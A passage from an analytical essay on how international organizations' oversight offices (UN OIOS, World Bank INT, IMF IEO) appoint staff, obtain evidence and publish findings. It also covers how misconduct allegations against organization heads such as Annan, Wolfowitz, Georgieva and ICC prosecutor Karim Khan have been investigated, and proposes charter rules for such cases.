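She had sent it to the group because OIOS was supposed to have its own panel for such appointments but had no staff senior enough to sit on one. The office had, in effect, lost its power to appoint a director. A founding document could prevent this by letting the office borrow panel members from other oversight offices.

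The judge called Appleton the "blameless victim" of a dispute between senior managers and awarded him $30,000 for stress and anxiety. He received nothing for lost earnings, partly because he had been slow to look for other work. Both sides appealed, and the United Nations Appeals Tribunal dismissed both appeals in *Judgment No. 2013-UNAT-347/Corr.1* (2013), with one judge dissenting on lost earnings.

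Ahlenius was therefore right that officials had wrongly obstructed her choice. The judgment does not establish that Ban wanted to weaken investigations, and the judge rejected the claim that the review group's concern with gender was discriminatory. For someone designing an oversight office, the motive matters less than the result. A group of officials who could not make the appointment themselves kept OIOS without a permanent head of investigations by declining to endorse a candidate.

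### How long the post stood empty, and the rule that followed

Lynch dates the vacancy to 2006, and the UN advertised the post for a third time in November 2010, so it was empty for at least about four years. Not all of the delay was due to the quarrel, since OIOS did not advertise the post until the end of 2007 and took almost another year to recommend anyone. Carman Lapointe, who succeeded Ahlenius, made filling the post an early priority, according to the United Nations' *Budget Committee Takes Up Annual Reports by Office of Internal Oversight Services*. Appleton, who had taken a job at the Global Fund in Geneva, did not apply again.

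Ban settled the legal question in April 2015 with a bulletin that reserved the selection of all staff at D-2 and above for the Secretary-General. The bulletin specified that OIOS could still start and conduct investigations on its own authority, but it did not exempt the selection of OIOS's directors from the rule.

The new rule soon faced a challenge. A permanent director of investigations had left by October 2015, and the UN advertised the job on 31 December. Heidi Mendoza, then head of OIOS, recommended three of the 180 applicants. The Senior Review Group endorsed her list, and on 2 June 2016 Ban approved the appointment of Benjamin Swanson, the deputy director in Nairobi. Guterres later promoted Swanson to Assistant Secretary-General, according to the United Nations' *Mr. Benjamin Swanson of the United Kingdom* (2021).

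One of the other two candidates, a deputy director in Vienna named Finniss, argued that the choice belonged to Mendoza. The United Nations Dispute Tribunal at first suspended the appointment because it looked unlawful. But in *Finniss v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2018), it ruled that a Secretary-General who delegates a power can take it back at any time, and that the 2015 bulletin had taken this one back. The judge saw OIOS's independence as freedom from interference in its work, which did not include the right to choose its own directors.

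The 2016 appointment took five months, a great improvement, and Mendoza kept some control because Ban chose from her list. But under this rule the Secretary-General decides who will run investigations into his own staff, and a deputy in OIOS who wants to be promoted needs his approval. The protections for the head of OIOS, which include the Assembly's approval, do not cover the person who runs the investigations day to day.

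Ban could easily change the rule because the hiring power came from a Secretary-General's bulletin. The Assembly had given OIOS its operational independence, but a later Secretary-General could withdraw the hiring power without asking the Assembly. An oversight office's founding document should include the powers the office needs to resist management.

### How the IEO hires

The director of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office chooses the office's staff. Under the office's *Terms and Conditions of Appointment for Non-Contractual Employees*, the director also assesses their performance, decides on raises within the Fund's pay scale and can dismiss them. Staff take instructions about their work only from the director or the director's delegate. The director must tell the Executive Board at least two weeks before appointing, promoting or dismissing anyone with managerial responsibilities,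 but does not need the approval of Fund staff or of the committees that review promotions elsewhere in the Fund.

Under these rules, Ahlenius could have told the governing body she had chosen Appleton and appointed him two weeks later. She could also have written the job requirements around him, and no one could have stopped her. The notice period gives the Board time to ask questions. This is a weak check on favouritism but probably the right one, because a stronger check would let someone block the appointment.

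The director appoints evaluators for up to four years at a time. Most come from outside the Fund, but those with a right to return to its staff have a conflict of interest, and how strong it is depends on their grade. Evaluators promoted to A14 or below while at the IEO keep the new grade, and their home departments must take them back. Those promoted to A15, the highest grade below management, get only a year in a suitable position, during which they may compete for a permanent one anywhere in the Fund. An A15 evaluator who plans to return therefore has good reason to avoid offending the Fund's department heads. Two years at the IEO also satisfy a requirement that some Fund economists change jobs, so ambitious staff may well see evaluation as a stage in a Fund career.

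Evaluators hired from outside face a different temptation, which is to go easy on a possible future employer. A manager hired from outside must wait 12 months after leaving the IEO before joining the Fund's staff, and an evaluator who has stayed beyond six years must also serve a cooling-off period. But an outside economist who leaves after three to six years can move straight to the Fund, and might be applying for a job there while drafting a report on it. Extending the 12-month wait to these economists would prevent this, but would make the IEO less attractive to young economists who hope to work at the Fund. A milder rule would require them to tell the director before they apply, who could then take them off any evaluation of the department they want to join.

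## Getting evidence and publishing findings

Oversight offices get most of their evidence from the people they examine. Managers write the files, decide where to keep them and know which ones matter, so even a well-staffed office may fail to establish what happened. When it succeeds, someone may still be able to delay its report or keep it secret.

### What each office can demand

OIOS has broad access inside the UN. The Secretary-General's bulletin that created OIOS in 1994 gives it direct and prompt access to everyone working under the UN's authority, and to all records and premises. Staff must answer its questions, and its investigators can examine email and files on UN systems. The UN's standard contract terms also require suppliers to cooperate. But OIOS cannot compel anyone else to cooperate. A former employee can refuse an interview, and a bank can refuse to disclose who received a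 payment. A government can also withhold evidence, which hampered OIOS when it investigated Israel's allegations against staff of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

INT has similar rights over the World Bank's own staff and records, but much of the evidence it needs is in the books of private companies. The Bank gets access to these by contract, requiring firms that bid for or win Bank-financed work to let the Bank and its auditors inspect their accounts and records relating to the bid and the contract.

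Suppose a road builder charges a project $2 million for gravel. INT can ask for the supplier's invoices, the delivery notes and the builder's payment records. If they show that $300,000 went to a consultant who did no visible work, INT has a good lead. But it has no subpoena power, so it cannot make the consultant's bank reveal where the money went next. It also needs a national police force to search a house or tap a phone.

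The Bank can punish a firm for obstructing an audit, even if nobody proves the suspected fraud. This is a serious threat to a company that depends on development bank contracts, but much less so to a shell company set up for a single bid or a firm whose books would reveal worse misconduct.

IMF evaluators mainly need internal papers and candid interviews. The Independent Evaluation Office's terms of reference entitle its director to information from management and staff, except material covered by attorney-client privilege. A memo from the Managing Director, *Staff Cooperation with the Independent Evaluation Office*, lists two more exceptions. The first covers personal information about employees and job candidates. The second is a "zone of privacy" for the Managing Director and the deputies, which protects their confidential communications with outsiders and within and between their own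 offices.

The first two exceptions withhold very little that an evaluator of policies needs, but the zone of privacy could withhold a lot. The reason for it is fair, since a finance minister would speak less frankly to the Managing Director if an evaluator might later read the record. But such conversations may well settle the Fund's largest loans, and the memo sets no end date for the protection.

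### Loans that are still running

Under its terms of reference, the IEO should avoid interfering with the Fund's operations, including current lending programmes. A critical report halfway through a loan could alarm a country's creditors or help the programme's opponents in parliament. But people who dislike an evaluation can use this clause to delay it.

The dispute over Greece shows how broadly the clause can be read. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Introduction* to its 2016 report on the euro area crisis, several Executive Directors and senior officials objected when the evaluation was about to start. The IMF had cancelled Greece's 2010 loan in 2012 and replaced it with another, which was still running. The objectors argued that the second loan continued the first, so any evaluation of the Fund's work in Greece would break the rules. On that reading, the office could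 be barred indefinitely from evaluating the Fund's work in a country that keeps borrowing. The Board had taken a looser view in 2002, when it strongly supported an evaluation of a loan to Brazil that was still running.

The IEO followed the majority view and examined the three loans that had ended before 2015: Greece's first, Ireland's and Portugal's. It excluded Greece's second loan and the loan to Cyprus. The argument also left the IEO unsure how much cooperation to expect from the rest of the Fund.

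The IMF Independent Evaluation Office now handles this problem by setting cut-off dates. An evaluation normally covers events up to about when the IEO gives the Board its plan for the study. To set a later date, the IEO must consult Fund staff, and the chair of the Board's Evaluation Committee can mediate. The IEO may use public documents from any date. This compromise is sensible because it lets evaluators study the early years of a policy without commenting on current negotiations.

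### The missing records on Greece

The evaluation dealt with one of the most disputed decisions in the Fund's history, its agreement in May 2010 to lend Greece €30 billion. The loan was about 32 times Greece's quota, the subscription that determines how much a member can normally borrow. The usual ceiling was six times the quota. The Fund's rules allowed such a large loan only if the country's debt was sustainable with high probability, and the IMF did not think Greece's was. It changed the rule so that the loan could go ahead without Greece's creditors first taking losses.

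*The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016), a report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO), says that the office needed more than a year to get some of the available documents. Officials had prepared many papers outside the regular channels and sometimes kept them in personal files. Staff searched for written records on some sensitive matters and could not find them. The IEO received other papers only after the Managing Director intervened, by which time a draft of the report had already gone to staff for comment. It got staff documents on informal Board meetings only after the Evaluation Committee clarified the terms of access in April 2016, three months before the Board discussed the report.

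The evaluators could not say whether they had seen everything relevant. In some instances they could not tell who had made a decision or what information was available at the time, and they could not separate the role of management from that of staff.

The IEO still had enough evidence to criticize the process severely. It found that the Fund had followed its policy on exceptionally large loans only perfunctorily, and had changed the rule without its usual careful review. The missing records mainly protected individuals, because the IEO could show that the Fund had decided badly but not always who was responsible.

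This does not prove that anyone hid or destroyed evidence. The IEO acknowledged that staff had supplied a large volume of documents and put generous resources into the search. People working through a financial panic may keep poor records without meaning to hide anything. But a crisis doesn't excuse an organization's poor records, because its emergency decisions are the ones that most need examining later.

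Christine Lagarde, then Managing Director, defended the euro area programmes as a qualified success. She accepted most of the recommendations but rejected the premise of the first, which called for protecting the Fund's technical analysis from political intervention. She argued that the IEO had failed to establish that there was a problem. The fifth asked the Board and management to reaffirm their commitment to accountability and independent evaluation. Lagarde supported it and said that management and staff had always been committed to both, but her reply to that recommendation did not explain the missing records.

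The Executive Board "noted with concern" the IEO's difficulty in obtaining confidential documents and welcomed its suggestions for better access. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMF rebuked over role in troika* (2016) is slightly unfair in saying that the Board's formal response to the problem only noted concern. But the directors didn't ask who had kept official papers in personal files, and some of the disputed records concerned the Board's own informal meetings.

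### The access rules of 2017

In February 2017 the Board approved management's plan for responding to the evaluation, and new guidance to staff followed, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Annual Report 2017* (2017). This guidance, the memo that describes the zone of privacy, replaced a 2002 memo.

Under the memo, staff must supply what the IEO asks for unless an exception applies, and must accept interviews. They need not tell their supervisors, and the IEO does not tell management whom it has interviewed. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Cooperation with IMF Staff* adds that the Fund encourages staff to volunteer relevant papers. These are good rules, especially the secrecy about interviews, because an economist who criticizes a department head may want to work in that department again.

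If staff and the IEO disagree about a document, the Strategy, Policy and Review Department first tries to settle the dispute. This role is awkward because the department helps shape the lending policies that the IEO evaluates. The chair of the Evaluation Committee can then mediate, and the IEO can appeal to the Executive Board. The IEO sets a target date for each request, but the memo includes no penalty for departments that miss it.

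The memo's larger gap is that it covers only documents that already exist. The IEO had also suggested clear guidelines for recording how staff and management reach important lending decisions, and for keeping records of informal Board meetings, but the memo contains neither. A new organization could require a short note in a central registry for every major decision, listing the people who made it, the options they considered and the analysis they had. Such a note might take an hour to write and could have saved the evaluators months in the Greek case.

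### How OIOS publishes

In December 2004, General Assembly resolution 59/272 gave every member state the right to see any OIOS report on request. The head of OIOS can modify a report to protect confidentiality or the rights of people under investigation, or withhold it in extraordinary circumstances, but must give the requesting state a reason. This power belongs to the head of OIOS rather than the Secretary-General, who might otherwise remove embarrassing findings and call them confidential.

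A right to request reports is of limited use to a small delegation, which has to know that a report exists and find time to ask for it. The public had no such right. Since June 2013, the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services has published its internal audit reports 30 days after issuing them. Its online list gives release dates in advance, so anyone can notice if a report fails to appear. For example, an audit of food rations for peacekeepers in Lebanon was due out on 16 November 2026.

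OIOS publicly posts only a small part of its work. In the year to June 2025, 126 of its 794 reports, or about one in six, were audits and evaluations, and the rest came from investigations. There are good reasons not to publish investigation reports in full, since many concern named people whom OIOS may have cleared. OIOS can also keep parts of its other work confidential. In that year's annual report, it said that the UN's technology office had rejected a recommendation about recovery planning, but not what the recommendation was.

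### From an INT investigation to a ban on a firm

INT's full investigation reports are confidential, and outsiders see at most a summary or a version redacted by the Bank. Some secrecy is necessary because a project office may have only a few employees, and a single detail about a payment could reveal which of them spoke to investigators. But the Bank can also use redaction to spare itself or a borrowing government embarrassment, and readers cannot tell why a paragraph is missing.

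Firms accused of fraud get to see much more. INT sends its accusations and evidence, including anything that helps the firm, to the Bank's Suspension and Debarment Officer. If the officer decides the evidence shows that the firm more likely than not broke the rules, the officer sends the firm a notice with a proposed penalty and usually suspends it from new Bank-financed contracts. The officer can agree to withhold particular evidence from the firm if disclosing it might endanger someone.

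The firm then has 90 days to contest the case before the Sanctions Board, which looks at the evidence afresh and publishes its decisions. If the firm does not respond, the proposed penalty takes effect. The usual starting point is a three-year ban, which ends only when the firm has met conditions such as setting up a proper compliance programme. The other development banks in the agreement normally also enforce any ban longer than a year. INT can also settle a case with a firm, subject to review by others in the Bank.

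Either the officer or the Sanctions Board can reject a weak case, which partly makes up for the secrecy of INT's reports. But the sanctions process judges firms and not the Bank, so taxpayers in the borrowing country cannot learn from it how the Bank's own supervisors missed the fraud.

### Files that courts cannot demand

If INT finds evidence of a crime, it can refer the matter to national authorities, who have the search and subpoena powers it lacks. But the Bank's founding treaty makes its archives inviolable, so a court trying the case cannot order INT to produce its files. In *World Bank Group v. Wallace* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada explained how far this protection goes.

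INT received tips that people at SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering company, were planning to bribe officials in Bangladesh to win a contract to supervise construction of the Padma Bridge. INT shared informants' emails and its own reports with the Canadian police, who used the information to get permission for wiretaps. Prosecutors then charged four men. To challenge the wiretaps, the defence asked for INT's records and for testimony from its investigators. The trial judge ordered the Bank to produce documents, partly because he thought it had given up its immunity by helping the police.

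The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the order. It held that the immunity protected the Bank's stored documents in general, and that sharing some of them with the police did not give up protection for the rest. The investigators had immunity for their official work unless the Bank expressly waived it. The court also found that the defence had not shown that the records were relevant to its challenge, so the Bank would have won even without immunity.

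The best argument for the ruling is that if a Canadian judge could open INT's archives, a judge in a country whose ministers were under suspicion might try to do the same, which could expose the informants. The Bank would also be less willing to help the police if each document it shared put all the others at risk of disclosure.

The argument against it is that defendants cannot check what INT left out. In 2017 the trial judge excluded the wiretap evidence, describing the information behind it as little more than rumour, and the prosecution collapsed. SNC-Lavalin Inc. had already accepted a ten-year ban from Bank-financed work in a 2013 settlement, which also covered a project in Cambodia. The two outcomes are compatible, since a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof than a Bank sanction, but they show that evidence sufficient for the Bank may fail in court.

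An organization could keep its immunity and still treat defendants more fairly. Whenever it referred a case to the police, it could have a retired judge read the whole file and release anything that helped the accused, with informants' names removed.

### How the IEO publishes

Fund staff can comment on a draft IEO report, but the IEO need not accept their comments. Once the IEO's director has approved the final version, nobody can alter it except to make minor factual corrections. The Managing Director gives the Board a written response to each recommendation before the Board discusses the report. The report normally comes out after that discussion, with the Managing Director's response and a summary of the Board's views. The euro area evaluation came out nine days after the Board discussed it.

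The Board can block publication of an IEO report only in exceptional circumstances, and management cannot block it at all. The Board could, however, delay publication by putting off its discussion of the report. The IEO needs a member government's consent to disclose information that the government gave the Fund in confidence.

Management has a stronger influence over what happens next. When the Board discusses a recommendation, a director who says nothing about it counts as agreeing with management, so directors who want to back the IEO have to say so on each recommendation. If management opposes a recommendation, and 10 of the 25 directors support the IEO, 6 support management and 9 are silent, the IEO loses by 15 to 10, ignoring the directors' different voting weights, even though most of those who spoke supported it.

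The Board also endorses only the general recommendation, not the specific suggestions under it. In its euro area report, the IEO put its proposals on record-keeping under a recommendation to reaffirm a commitment to accountability, which hardly anyone could oppose and management could satisfy quite easily. An evaluator that wants an organization to keep better records should make that the recommendation.

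### How many recommendations managers carry out

UN managers accept almost all OIOS recommendations. Outside peace operations, they rejected three of the 576 made in the year to June 2025. Including peace operations, OIOS issued 1,314 recommendations that year and closed 1,523, reducing the number outstanding from 1,209 to 1,000, about half of which were not yet due. In calendar 2025, it made 761 recommendations on peace operations (UN Office of Internal Oversight Services, 2026).

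Recommendations are sometimes closed without being fully carried out. OIOS listed 168 as closed without implementation, including 74 that were too difficult or no longer practicable. Some of the other closures were reasonable, such as those where managers had already done most of what OIOS wanted. But 131 of the 168 dated from 2021 or earlier, and closing such old recommendations probably accounts for much of the drop OIOS reported in the Secretariat's backlog of recommendations more than four years old, from 107 to 41.

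OIOS's audits that year identified about $4.2 million that the UN could try to recover, and the UN recovered $125,925, or 3 per cent, in the same period. The final share may be higher, because one audit, on residential security in Ethiopia, accounted for about $700,000 of the $4.2 million and came out three days before the year ended. Still, when an auditor announces how much money could be recovered, a governing body should ask how much has been recovered.

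INT's work is harder to measure this way because its cases lead mainly to penalties and referrals. Its investigations can also reveal weaknesses in how the Bank supervises projects, but the Bank decided in 2008 not to release the action plans that address these weaknesses, so outsiders cannot easily check whether managers fixed them.

Within six months of the Board endorsing the recommendations, IMF management must present a plan for carrying them out. The Fund's Office of Internal Audit then tracks the actions in each plan. In November 2024 it reported on 91 actions, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office. The Fund had completed a record 49, and 42 remained open, 13 of them overdue. The report used a stricter definition of overdue than earlier reports, which counted only actions more than a year late, so comparing them is difficult. The IMF's *Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report*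 (2025) assessed another year's progress on 48 actions.

These figures measure whether management did what it promised, which may be less than the IEO recommended. In December 2024 the Board endorsed five recommendations on exceptionally large loans, including a dedicated review of the policy. The Evaluation Committee discussed management's plan seven months later. The plan included some early steps, such as clearer guidance on consulting Executive Directors, but left the remaining recommendations to the dedicated review, which would start only after another review had finished. Management can therefore stay on schedule for years before changing the policy the IEO criticized.

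## Investigating the head of the organization

OIOS and INT each report to the head of their organization, whom they might have to investigate. The IEO does not investigate people. The World Bank's President also chooses INT's head. Under the World Bank's terms for its Audit Committee, five people draw up the shortlist for that job, and three of them represent senior management. The terms contain no procedure for handling an allegation against the President.

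A brave investigator could open a case anyway, but witnesses would know that the suspect might read their statements. Organizations have therefore gone outside their oversight offices when their leaders came under suspicion, and they have mostly improvised the procedure.

### The oil-for-food inquiry

From 1996 to 2003, the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil under UN supervision despite sanctions and spend most of the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods. Saddam Hussein's government collected about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks from the companies involved. OIOS audited parts of the programme. In 2000 the head of OIOS, Dileep Nair, wanted to assess how vulnerable the programme was to abuse, but Benon Sevan, who ran it, and Louise Fréchette, the Deputy Secretary-General, reportedly refused because of the cost.

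In January 2004 an Iraqi newspaper published a list of people, including Sevan, who had supposedly received oil allocations. Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, also faced questions because his son Kojo had worked for Cotecna, a Swiss company with a UN contract to inspect goods entering Iraq. OIOS could not have cleared Annan convincingly even if he had done nothing wrong.

In April 2004 Annan appointed Paul Volcker, who later reviewed INT, to lead a three-member panel with Richard Goldstone, a South African judge, and Mark Pieth, a Swiss law professor. Annan was himself under scrutiny, but he had ordered the inquiry and picked the investigators. The Security Council partly made up for this by endorsing the panel and calling on governments to cooperate with it, after which it would have been hard for Annan to shut the inquiry down.

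The panel had its own staff but no power to compel witnesses. It published its main findings on Annan in March 2005, after 11 months, and its final report that October. It found no evidence that he had influenced the choice of Cotecna, but it criticized his response in January 1999, when a British newspaper reported his son's connection to the company. Annan had asked the UN's head of management to look into it, and the resulting inquiry took about a day. The panel thought he should have sent the matter to OIOS or the UN's lawyers.

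When reporters asked Annan whether he would resign, he said "Hell, no", and he served out his term. No group of governments voted on whether he should stay, and the UN Charter contains no procedure for removing a Secretary-General. Two of the panel's investigators left soon after the March report, reportedly because they thought it was too easy on him. The panel had published its evidence at length, so outsiders could at least judge that complaint themselves.

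### Paul Wolfowitz and the Bank's directors

When Paul Wolfowitz became President of the World Bank in 2005, he told the Board that his partner, Shaha Riza, worked at the Bank. The Board's Ethics Committee advised moving her to a job outside his authority and compensating her for the disruption to her career. Wolfowitz then told the head of human resources what terms to offer. Riza went to the US State Department but stayed on the Bank's payroll. Her salary rose from about $133,000 to $180,000, and later to about $194,000. The Ethics Committee received an anonymous complaint in early 2006 but did not pursue it.

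The details reached the press in spring 2007. INT was a poor choice to investigate the case because its head was also Counselor to the President. The Board instead assigned it to seven of its own directors. They reported in mid-May, about six weeks after the first press reports, that Wolfowitz had violated the Bank's conflict-of-interest rules and his own contract. He replied that he had followed the Ethics Committee's advice in good faith and that the group had treated him unfairly.

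On 17 May the Board announced that Wolfowitz would resign at the end of June. In the same statement, it accepted his assurance that he had acted ethically and in good faith, and said that a number of people had made mistakes.

This was the fastest of the four inquiries, partly because the Board could question anyone it chose and could dismiss the President. But Wolfowitz's defence rested on advice from one of the Board's own committees, so the directors were judging a dispute in which the Board was involved. Many of them had also spent the previous year fighting him over his anti-corruption strategy. The seven directors had found that he broke the rules, but the full Board's final statement came close to saying that he had done nothing wrong, apparently in exchange for his quick departure.

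### A law firm's report and two Boards

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In 2020, staff reported irregularities in its data, and in January 2021 the Bank hired WilmerHale, a US law firm, to investigate. The firm interviewed more than three dozen people and reviewed about 80,000 documents. The Bank published the firm's report on 16 September 2021 and discontinued *Doing Business* the same day.

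WilmerHale's most serious findings concerned the report for 2018. A draft showed China falling from 78th to 85th, but the published version kept it at 78th. According to the firm, an adviser and Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive officer under its President, had pressed staff to change China's data. The Bank was negotiating a capital increase at the time and wanted China's support.

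The Bank had commissioned the report, but by 2021 Georgieva was the IMF's Managing Director, so the IMF's Executive Board had to decide what to do about it. Georgieva rejected the findings. Her lawyer complained that WilmerHale had told her she was a witness, not a subject of the inquiry, and that she had no proper chance to answer the accusations before they came out. The firm said it had followed the Bank's rules.

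The IMF's directors questioned WilmerHale's lawyers and Georgieva. On 11 October, at their eighth meeting on the subject, they decided that the information did not "conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role. They reaffirmed their full confidence in her.

The Board took only 25 days, but it applied a demanding test, "conclusively", that the directors had not announced in advance. They might have reached a different answer if they had asked whether the accusation was more likely true than false. Outsiders cannot tell, because the Board did not explain which witnesses it believed. WilmerHale's report would also have been more persuasive with a full reply from Georgieva to the accusations.

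### Karim Khan and the borrowed investigators

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and similar offences. Karim Khan, a British barrister, became its prosecutor in 2021. He ran only one part of the court, but did so independently. Only the court's 125 member states, which meet as the Assembly of States Parties, could remove him. The court's own oversight office, the Independent Oversight Mechanism, answers to the Assembly.

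In May 2024 a third party told the Mechanism that Khan had harassed a member of his staff. According to the Assembly of States Parties' *President of the ASP statement on alleged misconduct*, the Mechanism asks for an alleged victim's consent before it investigates. The woman declined to file a complaint and would neither confirm nor deny the report, so the Mechanism did not proceed. The allegations became public in October, and Khan then asked the Mechanism to investigate them.

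In November the president of the Assembly of States Parties sought an outside investigation instead, partly because of "perceptions of possible and future conflicts of interest". OIOS took the case. Jimenez, a scholar of the court's governance, objects that the Assembly's leaders never published a legal analysis of why the court's own office was unsuitable. The criticism is fair, but that office's first contact with the complainant had produced no result, so it was not in a good position to start again.

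OIOS spent 13 months on the investigation. It interviewed Khan, the complainant and other witnesses, collected more than 5,000 pages of material and wrote a 150-page report, according to Journalists For Justice. Khan stayed in his job for the first six months, then went on leave in May 2025 and left his two deputies in charge.

OIOS delivered its report in December 2025, but the court could not act on it directly because OIOS works under the UN's rules and the court has its own definitions of misconduct. The Assembly's 21-member executive committee, the Bureau, therefore asked three outside judges whether the facts OIOS had found amounted to misconduct under the court's law. The judges took another three months. They could not gather evidence of their own, and their advice was not binding.

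#### Allegations and findings

The court has kept both reports confidential, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from the press. A lawyer on Khan's staff accused him of sexual misconduct, and he also faced allegations of retaliating against people who had reported it. Khan denies all the allegations. The American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA, 2026) cites media reports that OIOS concluded he had engaged in "non-consensual sexual contact" with the complainant.

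According to Middle East Eye, the judges unanimously found neither misconduct nor a breach of duty. Brussels Signal (2026) reports that they saw evidence of sexual contact without consent, but not enough to prove serious misconduct beyond reasonable doubt.

The Bureau overrode the judges' advice. Aaj News' *ICC votes to dismiss prosecutor Karim Khan over misconduct*, a Reuters report based on internal documents, says the Bureau concluded that Khan had an inappropriate sexual relationship with a junior lawyer and should lose his job. This conclusion is narrower than the one attributed to OIOS, because a prosecutor's relationship with a subordinate can be misconduct even if both consent.

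OIOS and the judges could agree on the evidence and still reach different outcomes if they applied different standards of proof. If the evidence makes an accusation 80 per cent likely to be true, an investigator who asks whether it is more likely than not would uphold it, but a judge who requires proof beyond reasonable doubt would not. The UN's own judges use a test in between, "clear and convincing" evidence, when they review dismissals for misconduct. The court and OIOS should have agreed which test would apply before OIOS interviewed anyone.

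#### The vote and Khan's reply

The Bureau suspended Khan on 8 June 2026 and referred the case to the Assembly. Khan told a Saudi television channel that the suspension was unjustified and violated the court's procedures, according to The Straits Times' *ICC prosecutor Khan says his suspension violated procedures* (2026).

The Assembly removed him on 24 July for serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty. The secret vote was reportedly 82 to 13, with 15 abstentions, according to Mwende's *ASP to grapple with choice of new ICC prosecutor* (2026). ABC News' *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* (2026) says that a motion to make removal harder had failed that morning.

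Khan's lawyers said he never had a fair chance to be heard and that the Assembly had defied the judges who examined the full record. They also complained that he could not address the session and that the court had rewritten its rules to his disadvantage, as AsiaOne's *ICC chief prosecutor removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations* (2026) reports.

The claim that he was not heard seems too strong. OIOS had interviewed him, and according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official*, the Assembly's material included his written submissions to the judges and the Bureau, along with the OIOS report and the underlying evidence. But the Assembly could easily have let him speak for an hour.

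Khan's complaint about the rules has more substance. The *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026), by FIDH and five other human rights groups, dates the amended rules of procedure to 5 December 2025, six days before OIOS delivered its report. An expert review had proposed a panel of this kind in 2020, so the Assembly did not invent the idea for Khan, but because it waited five years, it changed the rules in the middle of his case.

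Khan has no formal appeal, but he can try the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears complaints from the court's staff. Mwende cites two scholars who doubt that the tribunal's jurisdiction covers a vote by member states to remove an elected official. In a 2003 precedent that favours Khan, the tribunal ruled that the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had unlawfully dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, and awarded Bustani compensation. In late August 2026 Khan's lawyers were still considering their options.

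As of December 2026, the deputies are still running the office. Applications for Khan's job opened on 31 October, and the ICC's *Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties launches procedure for the election* schedules the vote for December 2027. If the vote takes place then, the deputies will have been in charge for about two years and seven months.

### Comparing a panel, a law firm and another organization's office

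| | Oil-for-food | Wolfowitz | *Doing Business* | Khan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the inquiry | Annan, with the Security Council's endorsement | The World Bank's Board | The World Bank | The Assembly's presidency, after consulting the Bureau |
| Who ran it | A three-member panel with its own staff | Seven Executive Directors | WilmerHale | OIOS, followed by three judges who gave legal advice |
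| How long it took | 11 months to the main findings on Annan, 18 in all | About six weeks | Eight months, then 25 days at the IMF | 13 months, then more than seven until the vote |
| What came out | The panel's reports | The directors' report | The firm's report | The result, but neither report |
| Who decided the outcome | Nobody formally; Annan stayed | The Board, through an agreed resignation | The IMF's Board; Georgieva stayed | The Assembly, by secret ballot; Khan lost his job |

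The law firm was faster than either the panel or OIOS, though the three inquiries differed greatly in size. A firm can put a dozen lawyers on a case within days, whereas a panel must first hire staff and find an office. An oversight office already has trained investigators, but they have other cases to handle. OIOS called the Khan investigation a priority, yet in mid-2025 the investigation still had no clear completion date, according to the Bureau's minutes published by the Assembly of States Parties (2025). OIOS was also short of investigators and had a record caseload that year, which probably slowed the investigation.

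The Volcker panel cost about $35 million, more than OIOS's share of the UN's regular budget for 2025. Most of that money went to tracing the dealings of thousands of companies, so an inquiry into one person's conduct should cost far less. Law firms are also expensive, since ten lawyers each billing 800 hours at $1,000 an hour would cost $8 million. Using another organization's oversight office is probably cheapest because its investigators are already on salary, but that office's own cases have to wait.

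A law firm is the least independent of the three, because the organization under investigation is its client, sets its terms of reference and may hire it again. This gave Georgieva's defenders an easy way to criticize WilmerHale's report, though it doesn't mean the report was slanted. Panel members usually have established reputations and no further business to win. Their weakness is that someone has to choose them during the crisis, and at the UN Annan chose them. ABILA notes that the Bureau never published its criteria for choosing the judges in Khan's case. An outside oversight office avoids this problem if it was chosen before the scandal.

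None of the methods guaranteed that states would accept the result. Committees of the US Congress ran their own inquiries alongside Volcker's, and the IMF's directors set aside the law firm's main conclusion about Georgieva. In Khan's case, 82 of the 110 states that reportedly voted or abstained supported removal, but the dispute over the judges' advice gave his supporters a respectable reason to reject the outcome. States are more likely to accept a result they dislike if they agreed to the investigator, the standard of proof and the voting rule before they knew whose job was at stake.

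### A procedure to fix in advance

A charter should require anyone in the organization who receives an allegation against the chief executive to pass it to the chair of an audit committee of outside experts within a week. Management should make no inquiries of its own. This rule would have prevented the one-day inquiry at the UN in 1999.

The committee would then have 30 days to decide whether to open an investigation. Seatzu (2026), a professor of international law, points out that the ICC lacks clear criteria for investigating its senior prosecutors. A workable test is whether the allegation is specific, would amount to serious misconduct if true, and has some evidence behind it. The alleged victim's consent should not be required, because investigators can preserve emails and travel records without making anyone testify, and the victim may be more willing to talk after the suspect has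 lost control of the office. The main risk of a low threshold is that enemies of the chief executive will file complaints to paralyse the organization. The committee should therefore screen complaints, and the chief executive should stay in post while it does so.

An organization's head should be investigated by another organization's oversight office, under an agreement signed years earlier. A second office should be on standby in case the first has a conflict of interest. The agreement would adopt the host organization's definition of misconduct, so that the findings don't have to be reinterpreted afterwards, and would set "clear and convincing" evidence as the standard of proof. It would also set a six-month deadline and provide a reserve fund for extra staff. A scandal on the scale of oil-for-food would still need a panel, appointed by the governing body and never by the chief executive.

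The chief executive should go on paid leave once an investigation opens. Wolfowitz and Georgieva stayed in charge throughout their investigations, and Khan stayed in charge for months while OIOS was interviewing his staff. The charter should name the deputy who takes over and bar that deputy from being a candidate for the job if it falls vacant, since an ambitious deputy would otherwise gain from a finding of guilt.

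The chief executive should receive the investigators' report and the evidence, with witnesses' names removed where necessary, and have 30 days to reply. Three judges from a standing list would then hold a hearing and decide within 45 days whether the investigators had proved misconduct. Every member state should get the full report, the reply and the judges' decision. The public should get the findings, the reasons and the reply, without details that could identify a complainant.

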